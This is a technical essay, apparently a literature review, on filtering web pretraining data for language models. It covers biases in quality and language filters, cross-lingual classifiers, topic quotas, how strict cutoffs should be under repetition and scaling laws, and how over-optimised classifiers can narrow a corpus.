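The students sometimes made opposite decisions about similar sentences. They would have removed an advertisement for a webcam site because it objectified the women working there. They would have kept an advertisement for an escort service in Hyderabad, and one of them wrote that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. All four filters passed both sentences. A threshold on any single score probably couldn't separate the two, and another pair of readers might not make the same choices.

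Other cases are clearer. None of the filters flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which belonged under risky behaviour. Dolma's toxicity classifier did flag a sentence about examining a wart by scraping off a little skin, though one student wanted to keep the sentence for people with the condition. The invented forum post about a brother's overdose would count as both practical information and first-person testimony, but its swearing and drug details might also count as reasons to remove it. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance, so the counts are better for identifying conflicts than for estimating how often each occurs.

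### Filters in other languages

English-language corpora lose some text before any quality score applies, because software first removes pages it classifies as probably not English. In Lucy and colleagues' data, one such program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from a site associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a single low-scoring topic about industrial equipment. But Asian sites had the lowest scores under all four language programs even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but misidentified because they contained local names of people, places and products.

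A quality classifier trained on some languages can also score text in others, with mixed results. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on numerical representations of text from a model that covers about 100 languages. One was trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its ranking of French web pages had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from a classifier trained on French. A classifier trained on Romance languages, including French, reached only 0.89.

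The Nordic classifier ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, but 90% of its scores for them fell below 0.027. A developer who set an absolute threshold of 0.5 on Nordic pages and reused it for French would discard nearly everything. A percentile threshold would select much the same pages as the French classifier.

A classifier trained on Romance languages without French had a correlation of only 0.71, and Turki and colleagues suggest that closely related grammars may interfere with one another. But this classifier also had a different, larger reference set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the languages. Turki and colleagues also can't tell whether the classifiers recognise good content across languages or the formatting that their reference sets share, such as Wikipedia markup and question-and-answer templates. If they recognise formatting, the reference set's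 style affects scores in every language.

Rebuilding a filter in another language can change what it selects. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) applied FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale for educational value to the Romanian part of a multilingual web corpus. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to rate more than a million pages, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. They kept pages that scored 3.5 or higher and compared the topics with those of English web text, using the same 24 categories as Wettig and colleagues.

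Before filtering, the Romanian and English corpora had broadly similar topics, though Romanian had more business, health and politics and English had more software and education. After filtering, the Romanian corpus had less science, mathematics and technology than the English one, and more business and food. Food and dining had made up a similar share of both corpora, but filtering raised that share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The two languages had different topic classifiers, which may explain some of the contrast.

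The volume of Romanian text also depends heavily on the exact threshold:

| Threshold | Tokens left (billions) | Documents left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 31.6 | 18.7 |
| 2.5 | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| 3.0 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 3.5 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Raising the cutoff from 3.5 to 4.0 removes 71% of the remaining tokens. On a test set of 100 pages, Gemma's ratings were typically off by about one point, twice the size of that increase. For a language with so little text, much of what a strict cutoff removes may therefore depend on rating errors.

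### Thresholds within topics, quotas and what they cost

The simplest fix is to rank pages within each topic, as the Olmo 3 developers did, and keep the same percentage of each. This cancels the term in the log-odds formula that every page on a topic shares, so only a page's rank within its topic matters. In Wettig and colleagues' pool, keeping 15% of every topic would raise the surviving entertainment text from 0.5 billion tokens to 2.4 billion and cut science and technology from 4.7 billion to 1.2 billion.

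That exchange is the main drawback. For a given retention rate, a single cutoff gives the highest possible average score, so any other choice lowers it. A developer who trusts the score across topics would discard 3.5 billion tokens of good science to make room for weaker pages about films and sport. The KL divergence from the original pool stays at −log 0.15, or 1.9 nats, because the retention rate is the same.

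Keeping the same percentage of every group also preserves groups that nobody wants. If a developer ranked pages within each format, the filter would keep 15% of the pages labelled as spam and advertising, or about 0.66 billion tokens, compared with 0.15 billion under FineWeb-Edu's single cutoff. The developer therefore has to decide which groups deserve a guaranteed share, a judgment about content that the quality score had seemed to make unnecessary.

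Wettig and colleagues made the judgment explicit by setting a target number of tokens for each combination of topic and format. They then took the highest-scoring pages in each combination until they reached its target, which amounts to a separate threshold for each one. To choose the targets, they trained 512 very small models on different mixes of topics and another 512 on different mixes of formats, then used the results to predict which mixes would do best on two benchmarks, MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Each set of 512 models took about 360 GPU-hours, so the two sets together used about as much compute as four of their full training runs.

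Adding quotas raised average accuracy on the nine benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM, compared with 51.6% for unfiltered text. On HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu alone had done worse than no quality filter (56.0% against 57.5%), and the quotas raised it to 62.5%. In this experiment, the quotas lowered the average quality score of the corpus but improved the model, as one would expect if the single cutoff had made the corpus too narrow.

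Quotas chosen this way don't restore the original mix. The best mix for MMLU had 26.3% science and technology and 0.1% social life, while the best for HellaSwag had 2.3% and 6.1%. The compromise between them cut literature from 4.9% of the pool to 1.3%, although both classifiers' own selections had increased it. Supply also limits the quotas, so Wettig and colleagues capped each topic's growth at a factor of 6.5, just under the maximum of 1/α, or 6.7, to avoid repeating pages.

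Gaps in dialect and authorship are harder to repair than gaps in topic. Setting a separate cutoff for each dialect requires labeling every page by dialect, and the models that assign these labels make many mistakes on web text. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would be a form of surveillance. Separate cutoffs also wouldn't help much where the unfiltered pool contains almost none of the dialect. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. Stranisci and colleagues more modestly suggest publishing, with each list, how often it flags text about different groups.

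### Whether the missing text would have improved the model

An audit that finds 97% of entertainment tokens were removed doesn't show whether the model needed them. The remaining half a billion tokens may already contain most of what the model would have learned about films, or the lost pages may have been its only source on thousands of minor ones. The pass rate would be the same in both cases. A removed document's value depends on what else is in the corpus, how long the training run is and what the developer wants the model to do, and a comparison of shares includes none of these. It can even be unclear whether a corpus needs more or less of a topic, since Wettig and colleagues' two benchmarks favored opposite changes in the amount of writing about social life.

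Exclusion can matter for reasons other than model performance, and it doesn't always harm the people whose text is excluded. Lucy and colleagues note that some website owners would rather keep their work out of training data. Showing that filtering made a model worse at something requires two training runs of equal length, one with the removed text and one without, and a test of both models on the kind of language or subject that the filter removed.

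## How strict a quality cutoff should be: training runs and scaling laws

A stricter quality cutoff raises the average score of the retained text but leaves less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Each additional pass improves the model less than the one before.

A made-up pool of one trillion tokens shows how this changes the best cutoff. Suppose that, on first use, a token from the top 10% is worth two average tokens and a token from the top 30% is worth 1.5. Suppose also that each repeat pass is worth 90% of the previous pass. The table gives the value of the whole run in trillions of fresh, average tokens:

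| Run length (trillions of tokens) | Top 10% | Top 30% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.37 | 6.51 |

Every row has the same documents and scores, but the best choice moves from the strictest cutoff to no cutoff as the run gets longer. Only training runs can show how large the quality gain really is and how fast repeated documents lose their value.

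### Sweeps at a single scale

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports an early sweep of four quality cutoffs on C4, using a classifier that Google had built for its own models. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version, trained it further on question answering, and compared its scores with those of a model trained on all of C4. The sweep also included an inverse filter, which drops the highest-scoring text.

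| Share of C4 kept | Average change in score | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| 84% | +1.0% | +3.7% | −4.0% |
| 73% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| 46% | +0.7% | +1.7% | −6.7% |
| 73% (inverse filter) | −3.1% | −2.2% | +2.1% |

The mildest cutoff did best on average, though all four beat the full corpus. The inverse filter did much worse than the ordinary filter that kept the same share of the data, so the score does carry information about how useful the data is. Each cutoff apparently had only one model, so I put little weight on the differences between the 84%, 73% and 46% rows.

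A much stricter cutoff worked with another score. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, asked a language model whether each C4 passage was informative enough for pretraining, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. They kept between 10% and 80% of the corpus and trained each model on 524 billion tokens. The full corpus had 184 billion tokens, so training on all of it took about three passes, while training on the top 10% took about 28. Models trained on the top 10% still beat those trained on the full corpus.

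The results at 20% retention separate the effect of the score from the effect of having less text. Each result is expressed as a fraction of the performance gap between an 800-million-parameter model and the next larger one. Training on a random 20% lost only 6.5% of that gap, even though it meant about fourteen passes over the data instead of three. Selecting the 20% by the yes-or-no question gained 33%, while selecting by perplexity, which favours text that another model predicts easily, lost 33%. At this retention rate, the choice of score mattered far more than the repetition. But these models learn to fill in missing spans of text, so the figures may not apply to models that predict the next token.

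Later public corpora also used strict cutoffs. Turki and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English text, using a tenth of the tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) describes how DCLM's developers kept the top 10% of documents from RefinedWeb, a version of Common Crawl already cleaned with rules. The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3.8 trillion tokens.

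A cutoff that works in English can be too strict in other languages. Turki and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens each. In French, keeping 15% of the corpus instead of 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. The same change in Spanish raised it only from 38.6% to 39.0%. Changing the random seed used to train the classifier moved French accuracy by 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point French gain is probably real, but the 0.4-point Spanish gain may be noise. In Arabic, which has less text, average accuracy was 37.6% when they kept 56% of the corpus, 37.1% when they kept 20% and repeated it five times, and 37.0% when they kept 10% and repeated it ten times.

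### What repetition costs

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, produced the standard estimate that about four passes over the same data do almost no harm. They also found that adding code or loosening a perplexity filter helped when text was scarce, though they still recommended filtering noisy corpora.

Fang and colleagues asked whether a developer who runs short of good text should repeat it or include worse text. They compared up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over RefinedWeb. DCLM-Baseline was selected from RefinedWeb, which is ten times its size. In each comparison, both training runs used the same total number of tokens.

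The answer depended partly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step and so limits how closely it can fit repeated text. These are the scores of models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where higher is better:

| Passes over the data | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
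|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the default weight decay, training for ten passes worsened the result by 0.061. Doubling the weight decay removed more than half of that difference, and with that change ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes. A developer who compares cutoffs without retuning weight decay will underrate the strict ones.

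The number of distinct tokens per parameter also matters. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. When DCLM-Baseline supplied far fewer distinct tokens than that, training on it repeatedly could give worse results than one pass over RefinedWeb. Small models trained for a long time tolerated more repetition.

The comparison uses only one pass over RefinedWeb. A developer with plenty of compute but little text could also repeat RefinedWeb, and Fang and colleagues expect about two passes over it to beat very heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline. Their result supports a strict cutoff for up to about ten passes over the filtered text, but it doesn't show whether a strict cutoff is still better at twenty or fifty.

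They also varied how often individual documents appeared. When they needed 138 billion tokens and had 3.8 trillion to choose from, a model trained on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1, compared with 44.6 for a model trained on four copies of a smaller, better set. When the pool was only about twice the size of the run, it worked best to repeat higher-scoring documents more often, up to a limit. Repeating the best text is therefore worthwhile mainly when the next-best text has run out.

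### The best cutoff loosens as compute grows

If both effects are real, the best retention rate should depend on the size of the training run. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that it does for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They fitted a formula that predicts the best cutoff from the compute budget, and concluded that filtering should be less aggressive when the budget is large. Good image–caption pairs were scarce in their experiments, so long runs had to repeat them, much as in the made-up example.

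*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, and without repetition. Its selection method, BETR, scores a web page by how closely it resembles questions from standard benchmarks:

1. A model converts benchmark examples and a sample of ten million web documents into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
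2. Each benchmark example ranks the sampled documents by similarity, and a document's score comes from the best rank that any example gives it.
3. A small classifier learns to recognise documents in the top 10% of the sample, then scores the whole pool.

The researchers used only the benchmarks' training questions, not the test questions. They applied the method to two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb (24 trillion tokens) and Nemotron-CC (6.3 trillion tokens). Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion tokens of web text that a language model rephrased.

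They trained over 500 models in all, 53 for each dataset, and fitted scaling laws to the results. A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training text. Theirs has the form

L = E + A/M^a + B/N^b,

where L is the loss, M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the trained models. A second curve converts the loss on each benchmark into accuracy. The compute for a run is about 6MN arithmetic operations, so 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens take about 6 × 10²¹. This was also roughly the largest run used in the fits.

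To find the best cutoff, they kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC by BETR score. Keeping 3% was best below 10²¹ operations and keeping 10% was best at around 10²². The fitted curves predict that 30% becomes best at 10²³. A smooth formula for the best percentage F at compute C is

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25.

On DCLM-RefinedWeb the exponent was 0.14 and the constant 0.006. The formulas give these retention rates:

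| Training operations | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 14% |

At 10²³ the formula for Nemotron-CC gives a best retention rate of 22%, and the closest of the four tested rates, in proportional terms, is 30%. The best rates for the two pools match at small scale but soon diverge. The best rate doubles when compute grows 16-fold on Nemotron-CC and about 140-fold on DCLM-RefinedWeb. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that the worst pages in Nemotron-CC are better, since its developers had removed near-copies across the whole pool and rephrased the lowest-quality text.

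Repetition can't explain the trend, because the longest of these runs used 152 billion tokens and the top 3% of Nemotron-CC has about 190 billion. The paper suggests that larger models can extract useful information from noisier and more varied text. Another experiment is consistent with this. When the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened the training, the best percentage grew as N^0.13. In the main experiment, the efficient runs kept tokens and parameters in a constant ratio, so each grew as the square root of compute. If the two fits combine as a simple product, the best percentage grows roughly as M^0.37 × N^0.13. By this rough estimate, making the model ten times larger would multiply the best percentage by 2.3, while making the run ten times longer would multiply it by only 1.35.

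The advantage of filtering over not filtering also shrank in longer runs. These are the gains in average accuracy over an unfiltered pool, for models with 7 billion parameters that kept the top 10%:

| Pool and score | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, DCLM's classifier | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM's classifier | 2.7 points | 1.0 point |
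| Nemotron-CC, BETR | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The curves for 3%, 10% and 30% cross, with a looser cutoff overtaking a stricter one. These crossings are better evidence for a looser cutoff than a shrinking gap, which isn't evidence on its own. Accuracy rises more slowly as compute grows, so even a filter that always saved the same proportion of compute would add fewer points of accuracy in longer runs.

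The fitted percentages also depend on which tasks the developer cares about. BETR scores documents by their similarity to the ten benchmarks that define "best" here. On 39 other benchmarks, a model trained on BETR's selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb scored 44.2%, the same as one trained on the unfiltered pool, while a model trained on the DCLM classifier's selection scored 46.3%. A developer who cares about a wider range of tasks might prefer a looser cutoff at every scale.

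### When the unfiltered pool wins

All of these pools had already been through rules that removed most of the crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether even those rules are worth having. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that each could produce with any model size and any number of training steps:

L*(D) = the minimum, over M and N, of the loss after training on dataset D.

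Searching for that minimum on the full crawl would take too much compute, so the researchers drew 670 million tokens at random from a pool of 240 trillion and applied five filters to the sample. Using a random sample kept the filtered and unfiltered sets in realistic proportion.

| Filter | Keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
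| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 |
| English | Pages that a language classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three and similar rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | High-scoring RefinedWeb pages, after deduplication | 2.1% | 14 |

They trained models of various sizes for various lengths of time, tuned the weight decay, and averaged the loss over three test sets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational text. At 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool still gave a higher loss than using any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss than all five filters. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss overall, 3.37.

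DCLM-Baseline was at a severe disadvantage with only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues also gave it 100 million. It still did worse, even with as many tokens as it would keep from a pool seven times the size. The comparison with the English filter is striking because the test sets are in English. The extra text in the pool consists of pages the language classifier had rejected, so either text in other languages improved predictions of English, or the classifier had rejected a lot of useful English, or both.

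They then added two kinds of deliberate junk to the pool. The first was text drawn at random from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. The second was additional web pages with the words of each page shuffled. Both kinds hurt models with 15 million parameters. In models with 330 million, the random strings did little damage, and the shuffled pages helped after about 11 billion training tokens in every mixture but one. In that mixture, shuffled pages outnumbered normal text eight to one, and the model was still improving when training stopped.

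Shuffled pages help because they still show which words occur together. A page about France that mentions Paris links the two words even when its words are shuffled. Shuffled text slightly hurt predictions at the start of a document, where there isn't yet enough text to show whether it is shuffled. With twice as much shuffled text as normal text, the loss was lower over whole documents but not on the first token.

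Mohri and colleagues offer a simple linear model of why size matters. Suppose a dataset mixes several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and each task follows its own simple pattern. A model of rank r can represent at most r independent patterns. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to predictions across the dataset. The lowest possible error is then

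σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + noise.

Suppose there are two patterns, one from junk with σ = 4 and one from useful text with σ = 3. A rank-1 model minimizes its total error by learning the junk pattern, which leaves an error of 9 on the useful text. If the junk is filtered out, the model learns the useful pattern instead. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so filtering doesn't improve it.

This explanation assumes unlimited data and inputs that the model can separate perfectly. It fits the contrast between the small and large models, but it explains only why junk becomes harmless, not why training on shuffled pages or rejected web pages lowers the loss. To lower the loss, the discarded text must also contain something the model can use elsewhere.

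### How far the result extends

The main results are test losses rather than benchmark scores. The test sets are fairly clean text, so they don't favour the raw pool, and three simple benchmarks showed roughly the same trends with more noise. But loss and benchmark accuracy don't always improve together. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Nait Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier improved benchmark results without lowering the loss on high-quality text. At a loss of 3.37, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in 29. Models this weak can't show whether filtering affects harder skills, such as multi-step reasoning.

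**Repetition.** For the same length of training, a filtered set repeats 1/α times as often as the pool, which is nearly eight times for RefinedWeb and about 48 times for DCLM-Baseline. The experiment therefore measures what happens when the developer has used up the good text, as Mohri and colleagues intended. It provides little evidence about runs that can draw on fresh, high-scoring text throughout.

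To estimate when raw Common Crawl would outperform filtered data at full size, the researchers enlarged the raw pool from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and compared it with RefinedWeb alone. For each model size, they looked for the shortest run on the pool that beat the best RefinedWeb result at any length. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest pool, three over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten over the largest, so a pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model never caught up on the largest pool.

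They extended this pattern to 240 trillion tokens, once by fixing the ratio at 600 tokens per parameter and once by fixing the number of passes at four. Both gave a crossover near 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest current training run at about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times smaller than the crossover, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks, because they imply very different training runs and both rest on the same small experiments. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and roughly 42 passes over the pool, while four passes imply about 170 trillion parameters. The billion-parameter crossover on the largest pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the projection extends to more than a billion times that much compute. Mohri and colleagues also estimated some of the crossovers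 by extending loss curves past the end of training. I would take 10³⁰ as a sign that the crossover for English is far beyond current runs, but I would not plan around the exact figure.

Duplicates could move it in either direction. A random sample of 670 million tokens contains few copies, but the full crawl contains many, so the raw pool has less distinct text than its size suggests. But DCLM-Baseline also has many duplicates, and Fang and colleagues found that quality filtering favours pages that appear more than once in the crawl.

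**False text.** Large models may absorb noise, but Mohri and colleagues expect fluent, false statements to do lasting harm. A model that trains on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. They model this by treating a prediction as a vote among similar training examples. If a share c of the votes supports the right answer, and a filter keeps wrong examples at r times the rate at which it keeps right ones, filtering lowers the loss by

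−log(c + (1 − c) · r).

Under the formula, a filter lowers the loss only if r is below 1. A perfect fact-checker, with r = 0, would lower the loss by 0.69 nats when c is 0.5, but by only 0.08 when c is 0.92. A filter that scores text on style, regardless of its truth, has an r of about 1 and gains nothing.

To estimate c, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, which gives a c of about 0.92. Results were similar in astronomy and college biology, and in world religions no page contradicted the answer. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, and pages that use specialist terms may be more reliable than most. Health rumours or political claims could have a much lower c, and a quality cutoff would help there only if false pages tended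 to score badly.

### Why filtering still helps in most training runs

There is still good evidence for filtering at ordinary training budgets. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Their filter, which uses a language model to rate samples from clusters of similar documents, raised average benchmark scores by a relative 1–5%. The largest run took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. At that scale, the BETR formulas give a recommended keep rate of 6–10% of an already cleaned pool.

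Whether filtering beats the raw pool depends on how much text is available as well as on compute. In Mohri and colleagues' smallest pool, the billion-parameter model trained on the raw pool overtook RefinedWeb after about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less compute than any run in the BETR scaling study used, yet in that study the strictest cutoff worked best at the smallest budgets. The main difference is that the BETR runs could choose from trillions of tokens and never had to repeat any, while RefinedWeb in the small pool had only 87 million tokens.

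So a developer should compare the length of the run with the size of the pool. If the run uses D tokens, the pool holds N, and the developer will accept k passes, the retention rate has to be at least D/(kN). The BETR paper gives 15 trillion tokens as typical for deployed models. With four passes, such a run needs 3.75 trillion distinct tokens, or 1.6% of the 240-trillion-token crawl. DCLM-Baseline is almost exactly that size, counting its remaining duplicates, so for English a cutoff as strict as DCLM's is just about compatible with a run of that length. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is too small, since it holds only 630 billion tokens and the run would need 24 passes. Arabic reaches the limit much sooner, which may be why the 56% cutoff did best there.

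This minimum only prevents excessive repetition. The BETR results suggest that large models should keep more than the minimum, but the two formulas differ too widely to show how much more. At 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the DCLM-RefinedWeb formula recommends keeping about a third of the pool, while the Nemotron-CC formula exceeds 100% at less than a tenth of that compute. The paper warns that the power law may fail as the percentage approaches 100.

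Small pilot experiments can therefore favour a cutoff that is too strict for the real run. This happens when a developer shrinks the model and the training run but selects from the full pool, so the pilot never has to repeat text. Shrinking the pool by the same factor as the run, as Mohri and colleagues did, reproduces the repetition but doesn't correct for model size. The developer also needs pilots at several model sizes to see whether the best cutoff keeps loosening as the model grows.

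## Experiments on over-optimising a quality classifier

A strict cutoff can hurt a model simply by making it train on the same text too many times. To test whether the score itself eventually selects the wrong text, an experiment has to train every model on the same amount of text with the same number of repeats, so that only the choice of documents differs.

### Gao's test with a fixed 40 gigabytes

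Gao ran an early test of this kind in 2021, using a rebuilt version of GPT-3's random threshold. The reference set was OpenWebText2, which consists of pages linked from Reddit. Gao filtered Common Crawl at six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, until each had yielded 40 GB. If kept and discarded pages were about equally long, the mildest setting needed roughly 70 GB of raw text and the strictest roughly 580 GB. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set for the same number of steps and tested it on 13 tasks.

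As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. On several tasks the models stayed near chance or the results were too noisy to show a trend. Most other tasks showed the same rise and fall, and the strictest filter was best on almost none of them. The turning point differed between tasks, and accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, dropped abruptly. Each filter setting apparently had only one model, and the error bars cover only variation from the choice of test questions, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

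The filter was milder than the discard rates suggest, because a random threshold lets some low-scoring pages through. Based on the published discard rates, the strictest setting moves the corpus an estimated 1.5 nats or so from the original, as far as a hard cutoff that keeps 22% of pages. DCLM kept only 10% of a pool already cleaned with rules, and its corpus trains good models. The strictness at which filtering backfires must therefore depend on the classifier, the pool and the tasks.

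Gao attributed the fall to regressional Goodhart. In the value-plus-error model, however, raising the cutoff never reverses the gains if the error is normal and independent of value. Independent heavy-tailed error could reverse them, but the mix of kept documents should then drift back towards that of the raw crawl as the cutoff rises.

Gao's second experiment found the opposite. A separate classifier, trained to tell books from OpenWebText, measured the book-like share of each filtered set. That share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Part of the drop in book-like text is built into the measurement, because pages chosen for resembling OpenWebText will tend to score as less book-like on this classifier. Still, the filter was clearly selecting more and more for one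 kind of text. This is consistent with either an error that depends on the kind of document or a corpus that had become too narrow. Nobody rated the documents, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### Better answers, worse predictions of the reference set

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with hard cutoffs. For each of five reference sets, they trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of documents and kept the top-scoring fraction of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. The language models trained on the filtered text had 350 million parameters and saw 8 billion tokens. Every cutoff left enough text to avoid repetition.

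The experiments measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and loss on the classifier's reference set. If the classifier selects text similar to its reference set, a stricter cutoff should improve both.

Accuracy generally rose as the cutoff became stricter. Only with a reference set of mathematical web pages did it eventually dip, probably because the selection had become too specialised. The loss on the reference set, however, fell at first and then rose with every set except ARC-Easy's own questions. With two of these sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers written by language models) and KnowledgePile (web text collected for its factual content), models trained with the strictest cutoffs predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

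### What a cutoff does to the reference distribution

The explanation starts from what the classifier learns. Let h(x) be the probability of document x in the reference set and p(x) its probability in the pool, and let r(x) now stand for their ratio, h(x)/p(x). An ideal classifier's log-odds are log r(x), as in the earlier calculation of how subjects get into the score, so a cutoff on the score is also a cutoff on the ratio, at some value τ. A document can pass because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. The kept distribution is p(x) · 1[r(x) ≥ τ]/α, where α is the retention rate. Since p(x) = h(x)/r(x),

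p_A(x) = h(x) · 1[r(x) ≥ τ] / (α · r(x)).

The kept text therefore follows the reference distribution, except that the cutoff removes reference-like documents with a ratio below τ and gives each remaining document a weight proportional to 1/r(x). Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as a hidden filter on the reference set that favours the part least like the web. That is true of which documents survive, but among the survivors, the weights favour documents more like the web, and those just above the cutoff get the largest weights.

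An invented example shows how this can produce both of their results. Suppose the pool and the reference set contain the same three kinds of text, and that text of each kind is alike in both. Suppose also that each model puts 99% of its probability on the mix it trained on and 1% on the pool's mix, since trained networks never give any text zero probability.

| | r | Reference set | Whole pool | Top 20% | Top 5% |
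|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.25 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanations | 2 | 30% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Worked answers | 10 | 50% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Extra loss on the reference set, nats per document | | | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.89 |

The looser cutoff removes the chat that dominates the pool, and the model gets better at predicting the reference set. The stricter cutoff also removes the explanations, which make up 30% of the reference set, and the loss on that set rises above its starting value. The share of worked answers grows at every step, so scores on a benchmark of similar questions would probably keep improving.

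Nait Saada and colleagues interpret the measured loss as the entropy of the reference set plus KL(h‖p_A). This divergence is infinite in theory, as is any divergence measured on text that a filter removed, so the shape of the measured curve depends on both the corpus and how well networks generalise.

Losses on data grouped by score support the general account. The researchers split KnowledgePile into ten parts by score and measured each model's loss on every part. As the cutoff became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom-scoring tenth, and the average across all ten formed the U-shaped curve. The top tenth's document representations were also the closest to those of ARC-Easy's questions. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that tenth improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile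 did not.

### Copying the reference set and filtering it again

Importance sampling reweights the pool to reproduce the reference distribution. In the invented example, it would give 20% chat, 30% explanations and 50% worked answers, with no extra loss. Nait Saada and colleagues used a version called CRISP, which divides the pool into clusters of similar documents and samples each cluster according to its share of the reference set.

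Models trained on data selected by importance sampling predicted the reference set better than those trained on data selected by the cutoff, as intended. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, the importance-sampling models also answered ARC-Easy questions more accurately. With OpenOrca, though, the cutoff gave higher accuracy. If much of a reference set is unrelated to the test, matching the set closely means training on a lot of unrelated text.

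They also asked whether a cutoff could beat training on the reference set itself. Real reference sets are too small for a fair comparison, so they made a large one:

1. They trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the reference set and kept the top 20% of the pool.
2. They treated this 20% as a new reference set and trained a second classifier to tell it from the pool.
3. They kept the top 1% of the pool by the second score.

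A model trained on the enlarged reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the final 1% reached 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering can be a better use of effort than collecting more high-quality text. But the enlarged reference set was loosely filtered web text, so the experiment mainly compares a loose cutoff with a strict one. It provides little evidence about a large corpus of books or carefully edited articles.

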